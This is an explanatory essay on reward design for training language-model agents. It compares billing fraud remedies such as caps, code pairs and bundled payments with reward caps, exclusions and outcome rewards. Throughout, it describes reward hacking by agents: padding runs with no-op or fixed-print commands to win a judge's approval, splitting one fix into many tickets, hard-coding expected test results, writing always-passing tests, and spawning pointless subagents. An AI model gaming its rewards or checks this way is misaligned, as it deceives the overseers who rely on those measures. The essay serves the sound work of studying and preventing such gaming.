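Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?*, give a general test. Rewards for intermediate steps are safe if, at every point in a run, each action that is best under those rewards is also among the best for the final outcome. By this test, the bonus for the key is safe in a building with no side door. A designer has to know such details about the task to use milestones, but not to use potentials.

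Still, imperfect milestones may be better than none. In the larger version of the key-and-door world, agents succeeded in 2.3% of runs with no extra reward. When the language model wrote the reward in one attempt, they succeeded in 58.3% on average, though results varied widely between attempts. Success rose to 97.6% when the model could revise the reward after short test runs, and reached 100% with a reward written by hand. But in a different world, where the agent has to avoid lava, the model's one-attempt reward lowered success from 64.4% to 38.2%.

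Why revising helped is less clear, because the prompts for revision also listed common mistakes. Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison with three language models on two tasks, giving both groups the same instructions from the start. None of the six differences was statistically significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons.

### Reward machines

A *reward machine*, a small automaton that runs alongside the agent, is a more systematic way to record which milestones the agent has reached. For the key-and-door world, its states could be "no key," "has key," "door open" and "finished." At each step, a labeling program checks which conditions hold, such as whether the agent is holding the key. The machine may then move to another state, and the reward depends on that move. *RM-VLM* (2026) describes the machine's states as external memory for tasks where the current scene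 isn't enough to determine the reward.

*Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (2025) describes an agent that has to reach a red triangle, then a green object, then a blue object that isn't a triangle. The reward machine gives 1 point when the agent has completed the sequence. Standing at the blue object earns nothing by itself, so the reward can't depend only on where the agent is. It depends only on the agent's surroundings and the machine's state together, as *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) explains. Ng and colleagues used the same idea in 1999 for a grid where the agent had to collect numbered flags in order. They added the flags collected so far to the state and made the potential rise with each flag collected.

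If a machine only moves forward, it rewards each move at most once. The agent also can't split a milestone, because the designer has fixed the list of rewarded moves in advance. Fixing the list works well for tasks with keys and doors, but it is harder for a research project whose steps nobody knows yet.

Machines that can return to an earlier state need more care. Suppose the machine gives the agent 0.2 points for picking up the key and returns to "no key" when the agent drops it. If there is no penalty for dropping the key, the agent can earn 0.2 points repeatedly by dropping the key and picking it up, which is the same problem as the vacuum cleaner's. With $\gamma = 1$, a 0.2-point penalty for dropping the key cancels the gain. This is the same as giving "has key" a potential 0.2 higher than "no key."

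*ARM-FM* (2025), a method in which AI models write reward machines, could miss this mistake. A second model reviews each machine, with instructions to verify that steps backward carry a penalty or a reward of zero. Zero is enough only if the agent can't collect the forward reward again. The reviewer must also check that the size of the rewards doesn't allow reward hacking, but the instructions don't specify what that requires.

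A reward machine also depends on correct labels. If a camera mistakes a spoon for the key, a forward-only reward machine rewards the agent for the key and never takes the reward back.

### What the score can miss

All of these methods need some measure of the state. Hu and colleagues could build an exact one because they chose the tasks. They left out open-ended requests to improve something and tasks that require a live service, since these have no hidden solution to compare the work with. But much of what people want from agents is open-ended. Counting the sales records an agent has repaired is easy, but judging whether a marketing plan is 60% finished is much harder.

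*Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method in which a language model divides a task into subtasks and writes a progress function for each. The method combines these functions into one potential and rewards the agent for changes in it. The theorem on potential-based reward shaping holds for any potential, so under its conditions a poor progress function can slow down learning but can't make a bad policy optimal.

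That protection disappears when the designer keeps the final score. If an agent gets the progress function to report 1 for worthless work, strict shaping takes the points back at the end of the run, while TEV would let the agent keep 0.25. Keeping the final score lets training learn from failed runs, but it also rewards deceiving the scorer. Rewarding changes didn't stop Osei's cleaning agent from covering dirt with a rug, because the rug permanently changed the sensor's reading. Hu and colleagues' 14 attempts at cheating are a sensible precaution, but they can rule out only the tricks someone thought to try.

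Even strict shaping can go wrong in training. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) describes experiments that rewarded language-model agents for getting better at predicting what they would observe next. Eleven training runs with this reward collapsed, even though it took the form of a difference and so looked safe in theory. In ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, the agents ended up predicting almost perfectly but completing almost nothing, presumably because an agent that does nothing new is rarely surprised. The runs used GRPO, a training method that can magnify tiny differences in reward when every attempt in a group fails. Hu and colleagues argue that TEV avoids this because its score measures real progress on the task.

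A score taken at the end of a run also misses results that decay later. An agent might restart a crashed server and earn the full reward without fixing the memory leak that caused the crash. When the server fails again on Monday, a new run begins with a progress score of zero, and the agent can earn the same reward again. The steps cancel perfectly within each run, but an agent that restarts the server every Monday still earns more in total than one that repairs the leak and is rewarded once.

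## Which billing remedies carry over to the design of rewards for agents?

The server that an agent restarts every Monday is like a patient who keeps returning to a hospital that is paid for each stay. Insurers have tried many rules against this and other forms of fragmentation, and most of those rules have a rough counterpart in reinforcement learning.

| Billing remedy | Counterpart for an agent | What it stops | What it invites next | Agent experiments |
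|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code pairs | Reward events that exclude each other | Double counting | Events that aren't on the list | None of a list, but a related method helped search agents |
| Unit limits | A cap on rewarded events per run | Unlimited splitting and padding | Filling the run up to the cap | Several, but few isolate the cap |
| Modifiers | Exceptions that the agent declares | Wrongful denials | False declarations | Apparently none |
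| Bundled payments | One outcome reward per run | All four forms within a run | Leaving work out or fooling the final check | Many, with mixed results |
| Readmission rules | Reward held back until a result has lasted | Repeating across runs | Avoiding tasks that might fail later | Apparently none |

### One repair, five tickets

An invented example shows how some of these rules differ. A coding agent works on a web shop where one fault in the checkout file makes ten tests fail. The agent fixes the fault, and all ten tests pass. It files the repair as five tickets, one for each symptom customers had noticed, and filing extra tickets has no downside for the agent.

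If each ticket earns 1 point, the agent gets 5. Capping the reward at three tickets per run lowers the total to 3, and an exclusion rule that rewards only one ticket per file lowers it to 1. An outcome reward of 1 point for passing all ten tests also gives 1, as does a reward equal to the share of tests that pass.

The last three rules look equally good unless the checkout file contains two separate faults. Suppose the first causes six of the failures and the second causes four.

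| Reward | One fault repaired, five tickets | Both of two faults repaired, two tickets | Only the first of two faults repaired, one ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point per ticket | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 point per ticket, at most three | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 point per ticket, one ticket per file | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 point if all ten tests pass | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Share of the ten tests that pass | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |

The difference between the last two columns is what the agent earns for the second repair. Under the exclusion rule it earns nothing for real work, which is a wrongful denial, and training would teach the agent to stop after repairing the first fault. The outcome reward gives a full point for the second repair but nothing for the first alone, so an agent that never makes both repairs learns nothing from making one. The share of tests passing gives 0.6 points for the first repair and 0.4 for the second.

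The cap causes no wrongful denial here, but an agent that repaired four real faults would earn only 3 points. The cap also allows a worse strategy, in which the agent files the first repair as three tickets, collects all 3 points and leaves the second fault in place.

Even the reward for passing tests fails if the agent can add tests of its own. After repairing only the first fault, it could write ten tests that always pass and raise its share of tests passed from 6 out of 10 to 16 out of 20.

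### Excluding events that overlap

A designer could copy Medicare's code pairs by listing pairs of events that overlap, such as resolving an issue and completing its checklist, and rewarding only one event in each pair. This is practical for a handful of events. But 20 kinds of event form 190 pairs, and an agent that writes its own event descriptions can produce events that nobody has listed.

Another way to prevent double payment is to pay only for improvements on the best result so far. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *StepSearch*, did this for search agents, language models that query a search engine several times before answering a question. Their training questions come with reference documents that contain the needed facts. Let $m_i$ be the closest match to reference document $i$ that the agent has found so far, and $c_i$ the closest match in the new search. With $n$ reference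 documents, the new search earns

$\dfrac{1}{n}\displaystyle\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max(c_i - m_i,\ 0).$

Over a whole run, these rewards add up to the average of the best matches, so the agent can't raise the total by splitting one search into three or by finding the same document again.

Wang and colleagues also subtract a redundancy penalty equal to the share of retrieved documents that earlier searches already returned. If the agent repeats a search and gets the same three documents, it gains 0 and loses 1.

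This penalty can cause wrongful denials too. Suppose there are two reference documents and the agent is still missing one. Its search returns two documents it has already seen and a new one that matches the missing reference document with a score of 0.8. The agent gains 0.4 for the new document and loses 0.67 for the two old ones, a net loss of 0.27, even though the search found what it needed.

Wang and colleagues had observed the agent repeating searches to confirm information it already had, which used up its budget and made it more likely to invent facts. The penalty for repetition is therefore more a remedy for waste than for an exploit, since repeats never earned the reward for new material.

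To see whether the penalty helped, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model with and without it. The table gives the share of questions the model answered exactly right on four sets of questions that require several searches.

| Training | HotpotQA | 2Wiki | MuSiQue | Bamboogle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 38.0% | 38.5% | 21.6% | 46.7% |
| Without the redundancy penalty | 37.7% | 30.0% | 19.0% | 39.2% |

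The penalty made a clear difference on two of the sets, a smaller difference on MuSiQue and almost none on HotpotQA. In a separate test with a 3-billion-parameter model, adding it to the reward for new material raised three of the four scores by less than two points and lowered the other by about three. Wang and colleagues found that the penalty didn't improve searching when they used it alone. It discourages the agent from fetching the same page again but doesn't help it decide where to look instead. The comparison measures answers, so it doesn't show how many repeated searches the penalty prevented.

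### Caps that bend

*PiCA* (2026), another method for training search agents, uses a softer version of a fixed cap. Each search receives a score, and from the third step on, training subtracts a penalty that can grow with every step. If the penalty starts at 0.1 and grows by half at each step, a useless search that scores 0.2 has a negative net score from the fifth step on. But the same penalties apply to a question that needs eight searches, so training subtracts 0.76 from the score of its last search.

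*SAAS* (2026) sets a separate search limit for each question. The model tries the question several times, and the limit is the smallest number of searches in any run that found the right answer. A correct run then loses a fixed amount of reward for each search above the limit. If the shortest correct run took two searches, a correct run with five is penalized for three. An insurer can't set unit limits this way because it can't observe several doctors treating the same patient from the same starting point. One weakness of the method is that a correct guess after one search sets the limit at one, so training penalizes correct runs that searched more to check the answer.

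Caps can also apply to the reward itself. *ThreadWeaver* (2025) trains models to work on several branches of a problem in parallel and rewards them for the time this saves. A model could inflate that reward by adding redundant branches, but there was no clear evidence that it did. The reward had a ceiling and a small weight, each run had a limit of 40,000 tokens, and the model had first learned from good examples of parallel work. With all four precautions in place at once, it is hard to tell which mattered.

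### Who grants the exceptions?

In the ticket example, a modifier would let the agent mark its second ticket as a separate fault. An honest agent would then earn 2 points for two repairs, as it should. But an agent that made one repair could mark all five tickets as separate faults and earn 5 points again. Doctors misuse modifiers even though an auditor may later read the medical record. An agent in training would try the mark in some runs, earn more in those runs, and so learn to use it more often.

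Some designers instead build exceptions into the training method. When a search agent's final answer is wrong, ordinary outcome training penalizes every search in the run, including those that found the right material. *Negative Advantages Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) describes a correction that collects the documents successful runs retrieved for the same question. If a search in a failed run found some of the same documents, the method reduces that search's penalty, and the reduction grows with their share of the results.

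In *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026), a teacher with access to reference evidence determines which steps get a smaller penalty. It penalized short searches for a single fact less than long searches that combined many terms. Narrow searches are probably better, but favoring them could itself teach an agent to split one search into several.

### One reward for the whole run

Like a bundled payment, an outcome reward does not increase with extra steps within a run, and there is some evidence that this can work better than rewarding steps. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) surveys studies of models that score reasoning. Scoring each step often works better for choosing among finished solutions, but when a model trains on its own fresh attempts, outcome rewards can do better, and step rewards can lead to severe exploitation of the reward.

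*Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (2026) points out that an outcome reward gives search agents no guidance on individual searches. Agents can also pass the final check without doing the task. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes coding agents that write the expected test results directly into the program, and agents that call a search tool but then guess the answer. A coding agent can therefore earn an outcome reward without making the repair, much as a hospital can profit from a bundled payment by leaving out rehabilitation.

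### Waiting to see whether a result lasts

For the server that crashes every Monday, the designer could hold back the reward until the server has run for a week. The agent would then earn the full amount for repairing the memory leak but nothing for restarting the server.

No experiment seems to have tested this, and one obstacle is time. Training can easily take more than a hundred updates, and if the rewards for each update took a week to arrive, training would take over two years. In a simulation, the designer could send a week's traffic to the server in an hour. That would catch a memory leak that grows with traffic, but not a fault that depends on the calendar.

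Holding a reward also makes it depend on events the agent didn't cause. If another program crashes the server while the reward is held, the agent loses its reward for a good repair. An agent that can choose its tasks would learn to avoid fragile servers, as a hospital might avoid frail patients if it had to pay for every readmission.

### Rules that can only subtract

*Lean4AgenticRL* (Wang, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) describes the most direct counterpart to claim edits for agents. Its coding agents are trained to write a plan and then carry it out in stages, such as reproducing a bug and verifying the fix. Every step of a run earns a reward based on whether the whole run succeeded and whether a judge considers the current stage complete. Programs check some of the completion conditions, and a language model judges the rest.

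The stage reward creates an obvious opportunity. If a stage calls for repeated attempts to fix and retry, an agent could run the same test command several times and look diligent to the judge. So Wang and colleagues added six automatic rules, written partly in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The rules flag

- the third identical command in a row,
- a command that does nothing or only waits,
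- a command that only prints fixed text,
- a script that only prints fixed text,
- a step without any action, unless it is the last, and
- a command that the agent runs again within a stage without having changed anything.

A flagged step can lose reward, but no step earns reward for obeying the rules, so the agent can't build up reward by issuing many harmless commands. The table shows the formula applied to one step.

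| Run | Stage | Ordinary step | Flagged step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeded | Complete | 1.5 | −1 |
| Succeeded | Incomplete | 0.5 | −1 |
| Failed | Complete | −0.8 | −1 |
| Failed | Incomplete | −1.2 | −1.2 |

The penalty for a flagged step is large in a successful run and small in a failed one. If the stage also failed, the flag adds no further penalty. These rewards apply only when none of the agent's attempts at a problem succeed or at least three quarters do. For other problems, the agent receives only the outcome reward, which does not reward appearing diligent.

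Wang and colleagues describe repeating a test command as something an agent could do, but the behavior they observed was slightly different. A 9-billion-parameter model trained without the six rules learned to get better ratings from the judge by using commands that print fixed text, placeholder commands and repeated commands that only read files. It repeated commands 66.8% more often than before training. With the rules, this behavior almost disappeared. The model without the rules also made 18.7% more tool calls than the one with them.

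The padding came with worse results. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, the model solved 44.0% before training, 49.4% after training without the rules and 56.0% after training with them. The version trained with the rules solved 33 more issues than the version trained without them. Since the experiment removed all six rules together, it doesn't show which of them accounted for the difference.

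In the same setup, the full method also did better than an outcome reward alone. Training on the outcome reward alone improved the model for about 15 updates, but by update 20 the model had fallen back to roughly its starting level. The model trained with the full method kept improving for all 30 updates.

The rules can still penalize sensible actions and miss useless ones. Checking three times in a row whether a server has started is sensible, but the third check triggers a penalty. An agent that wants to rerun a test for show could change an irrelevant file between runs, and the rule against repeating commands without changes wouldn't apply. The judge makes mistakes too. Wang and colleagues had another model review 5,912 of its verdicts on stages, and 4.8% were wrong, most often because the record was too long for the judge to read in full. An agent that pads its record would make that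 problem worse.

### Rewriting a run

The ticket example suggests a check that designers can do before training. They take a recorded run, rewrite it so that more events lead to the same final state, and compute the reward for both versions. If $\tau$ is the original run, $\tau'$ the rewritten one and $R$ the total reward without discounting, the quantity of interest is

$D = R(\tau') - R(\tau).$

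If $D$ is positive, fragmentation earns a higher reward. Each form of fragmentation needs its own rewrite of the run. To test for splitting, the designer can cut one edit into two. To test for padding, the designer can add a command that changes nothing. For repeating, the designer can undo a repair and then restore it, and for double counting, the designer can record a part of the job as well as the whole.

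*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) defines the total reward for steps as a sum with one term per step. An extra step therefore changes the total unless its term is zero or the other terms shrink to offset it.

In the ticket example, going from one ticket to five gives $D = 4$ under plain payment per ticket, $D = 2$ with the cap, and $D = 0$ under the other three rewards. Under the *StepSearch* reward, repeating a search gives $D = -1$. Replacing one search that finds two reference documents with two searches that find one each gives $D = 0$, as long as the results don't overlap. Gao and colleagues tested padding in a similar way by adding nonsense steps to correct solutions, and found that the total score went up.

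A designer has to decide what counts as the same final state. In the formulas Pan and colleagues use, a language model's state is the entire text so far, so a rewritten run never reaches exactly the same state. For a coding agent, identical files would be a reasonable standard.

Pan and colleagues note that minor rewording can change a learned model's scores considerably, so rewards from such a model also need a control. The designer can rephrase the run without adding events and measure how much the reward changes. A difference $D$ means little unless it is larger than this change.

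Cheng and colleagues found that total rewards can also be misleading if training then subtracts a baseline from every step. It is therefore safer to compare the numbers that training uses, and to try both rewrites that merge events and rewrites that split them.

The designer can also check for wrongful denials by adding a second real repair instead of empty events. The reward should go up, but it doesn't under a rule that pays for only one ticket per file.

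Passing the check doesn't guarantee that the reward is sound, because the check covers only the rewrites that someone thought of. A check on single runs would also miss the Monday restarts. To find those, the designer would have to compare a month in which the agent restarts the server four times with a month in which it repairs the leak.

### Where the comparison fails

Training searches for loopholes far more directly than a clinic does. Wang and colleagues trained their 9-billion-parameter model with 160 updates, each using 32 attempts at each of 32 problems, or about 164,000 runs in total. A loophole that few doctors would bother with could turn up in some of those runs and become the agent's standard behavior, so Medicare's error rates are a poor guide to how often an agent would exploit a similar rule. But a billing office can read the published rules and plan around them, while training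 can only reinforce behavior that has already occurred in some run.

Doctors also have professional standards, patients who may sue and a license they could lose. Medicare relies on those standards to keep urologists from putting too many samples in one jar. The joint-replacement bundles may have done little harm to patients for the same reason. An agent has nothing comparable at stake, so a designer who copies a bundle can't assume that the agent will do useful work that the reward leaves out. *ThreadWeaver* starts from good examples, which partly make up for this, but later training can override the habits they teach if something else earns more reward.

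In other respects designers are better off than insurers, who see a list of codes. Designers can read every command an agent runs and every change it makes to a file. They can also copy the state of a simulated environment and rerun the task from that point.

Designers usually set the boundaries of a run as well. *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that training setups for research agents fix the search tools in advance and limit each run's steps and time. An agent in such a setup can't postpone work to a later run the way a medical provider can move a service to the following week to bill for it separately. The main exception is written reasoning, in which the model often decides where one step ends and the next begins. Liu and colleagues describe methods that take this decision away from the model, for example by merging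 neighboring steps before scoring them.

Wrongful denials also affect doctors and agents differently. A doctor who loses a \$20 fee will probably treat the next patient the same way, but an agent that loses reward for a useful check becomes less likely to check at all.

### Agents that create their own work

Designers lose some of this control when an agent can create its own tasks or start *subagents* (separate copies of itself or other models that work on parts of a task). An agent that earns a point per completed task could then invent easy ones. There is little evidence on this, and most of it consists of precautions that designers took rather than measurements of what happens without them.

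*Kimi K2.5* (2026), a report on an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, describes training one model, the orchestrator, to divide a task among subagents. The orchestrator tended to do everything itself, so the developers added a reward for starting subagents. This created a risk they call "spurious parallelism," in which the orchestrator starts many subagents without dividing the task in a meaningful way. The report gives no figures for how often this happened.

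To prevent it, the developers added a second bonus for the share of subagents that finish their work. That bonus alone can't solve the problem, because ten trivial subtasks are easy to finish. But the developers also reduced both bonuses to zero over the course of training, so by the end only the result earned a reward.

They also limited runs by *critical steps*, which count the orchestrator's steps plus those of the slowest subagent in each group. If the orchestrator takes one step to start three subagents that need 4, 6 and 10 steps, the run has 11 critical steps. Splitting the longest subtask in half between two subagents reduces the number to 7. Adding twenty useless subagents that take one step each to the original three almost doubles the total work, from 21 steps to 41, but leaves the critical steps at 11, so this measure neither rewards nor penalizes padding.

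Designers who use a temporary bonus still have to decide when to remove it. The 2026 survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* argues that any bonus that gets a model to start using subagents will later give it a reason to use too many. The survey found no principled method for scheduling the bonus.

Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Agent Optimization*, train agents that can start copies of themselves, which can start further copies. An agent earns a reward for its own task plus a bonus for the share of its direct subagents that succeed. With a bonus weight of 0.4, an agent that solves its task and whose subagents all succeed earns 1.4, whether it has two subagents or ten. A bonus of 0.4 per successful subagent would have given it 1.8 or 5. Gandhi and colleagues chose the share as a precaution against rewarding agents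 for starting more subagents. However, an agent without subagents earns only 1, so starting one for a trivial subtask still adds 0.4 if it succeeds. They use the bonus only when the untrained model delegates too little.

*Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2026) rewards delegation only if the whole task succeeds. Delegating a subtask then earns a share of 1 point, based on how many of the *leaves* (agents that did their work without delegating further) the subtask accounts for. Delegating a trivial subtask that accounts for one of ten leaves earns 0.1. But if the main agent does nearly everything itself and delegates only one trivial subtask, that subtask is the only leaf, and delegating it earns the full point.

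Their method also includes something like a modifier that the agent must declare in advance. Before a subagent starts, the agent that created it writes the success criteria, and nobody can change them afterward. This prevents the agent from fitting the criteria to what the subagent produced, but not from choosing easy criteria. Lyu and colleagues therefore train the model to write criteria that give higher scores to attempts an outside check has confirmed as successful. They warn that if they rewarded the criteria through the task reward instead, the model could learn to write criteria and solutions that inflate each other's scores.

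The simplest precaution is not to reward the use of subagents, because their number is a poor predictor of the result. *From Delegation to Coordination* (2026) trains an orchestrator and its subagents on the final result alone, and measures cost and speed without including them in the reward. In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026), parallel subagents raised the final score only slightly on ordinary tasks, at several times the cost of a single agent.

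Orchestrators can also encourage bad habits by giving more work to the agents that have them. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), an orchestrator could pick one of four coding agents for each task, based partly on how often their earlier work had passed its tests. One of the four had learned to exploit flawed tests, and several orchestrators chose it more often than they chose an honest version of the same model. An agent that learned to split its work into many successful tickets might get more work in the same way.

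Caps and exclusion rules would have to cover the orchestrator and all its subagents together. Otherwise one agent could file a ticket for a whole repair and another could file tickets for the parts of that repair, much as two doctors can avoid Medicare's discount by each billing for one endoscopy.
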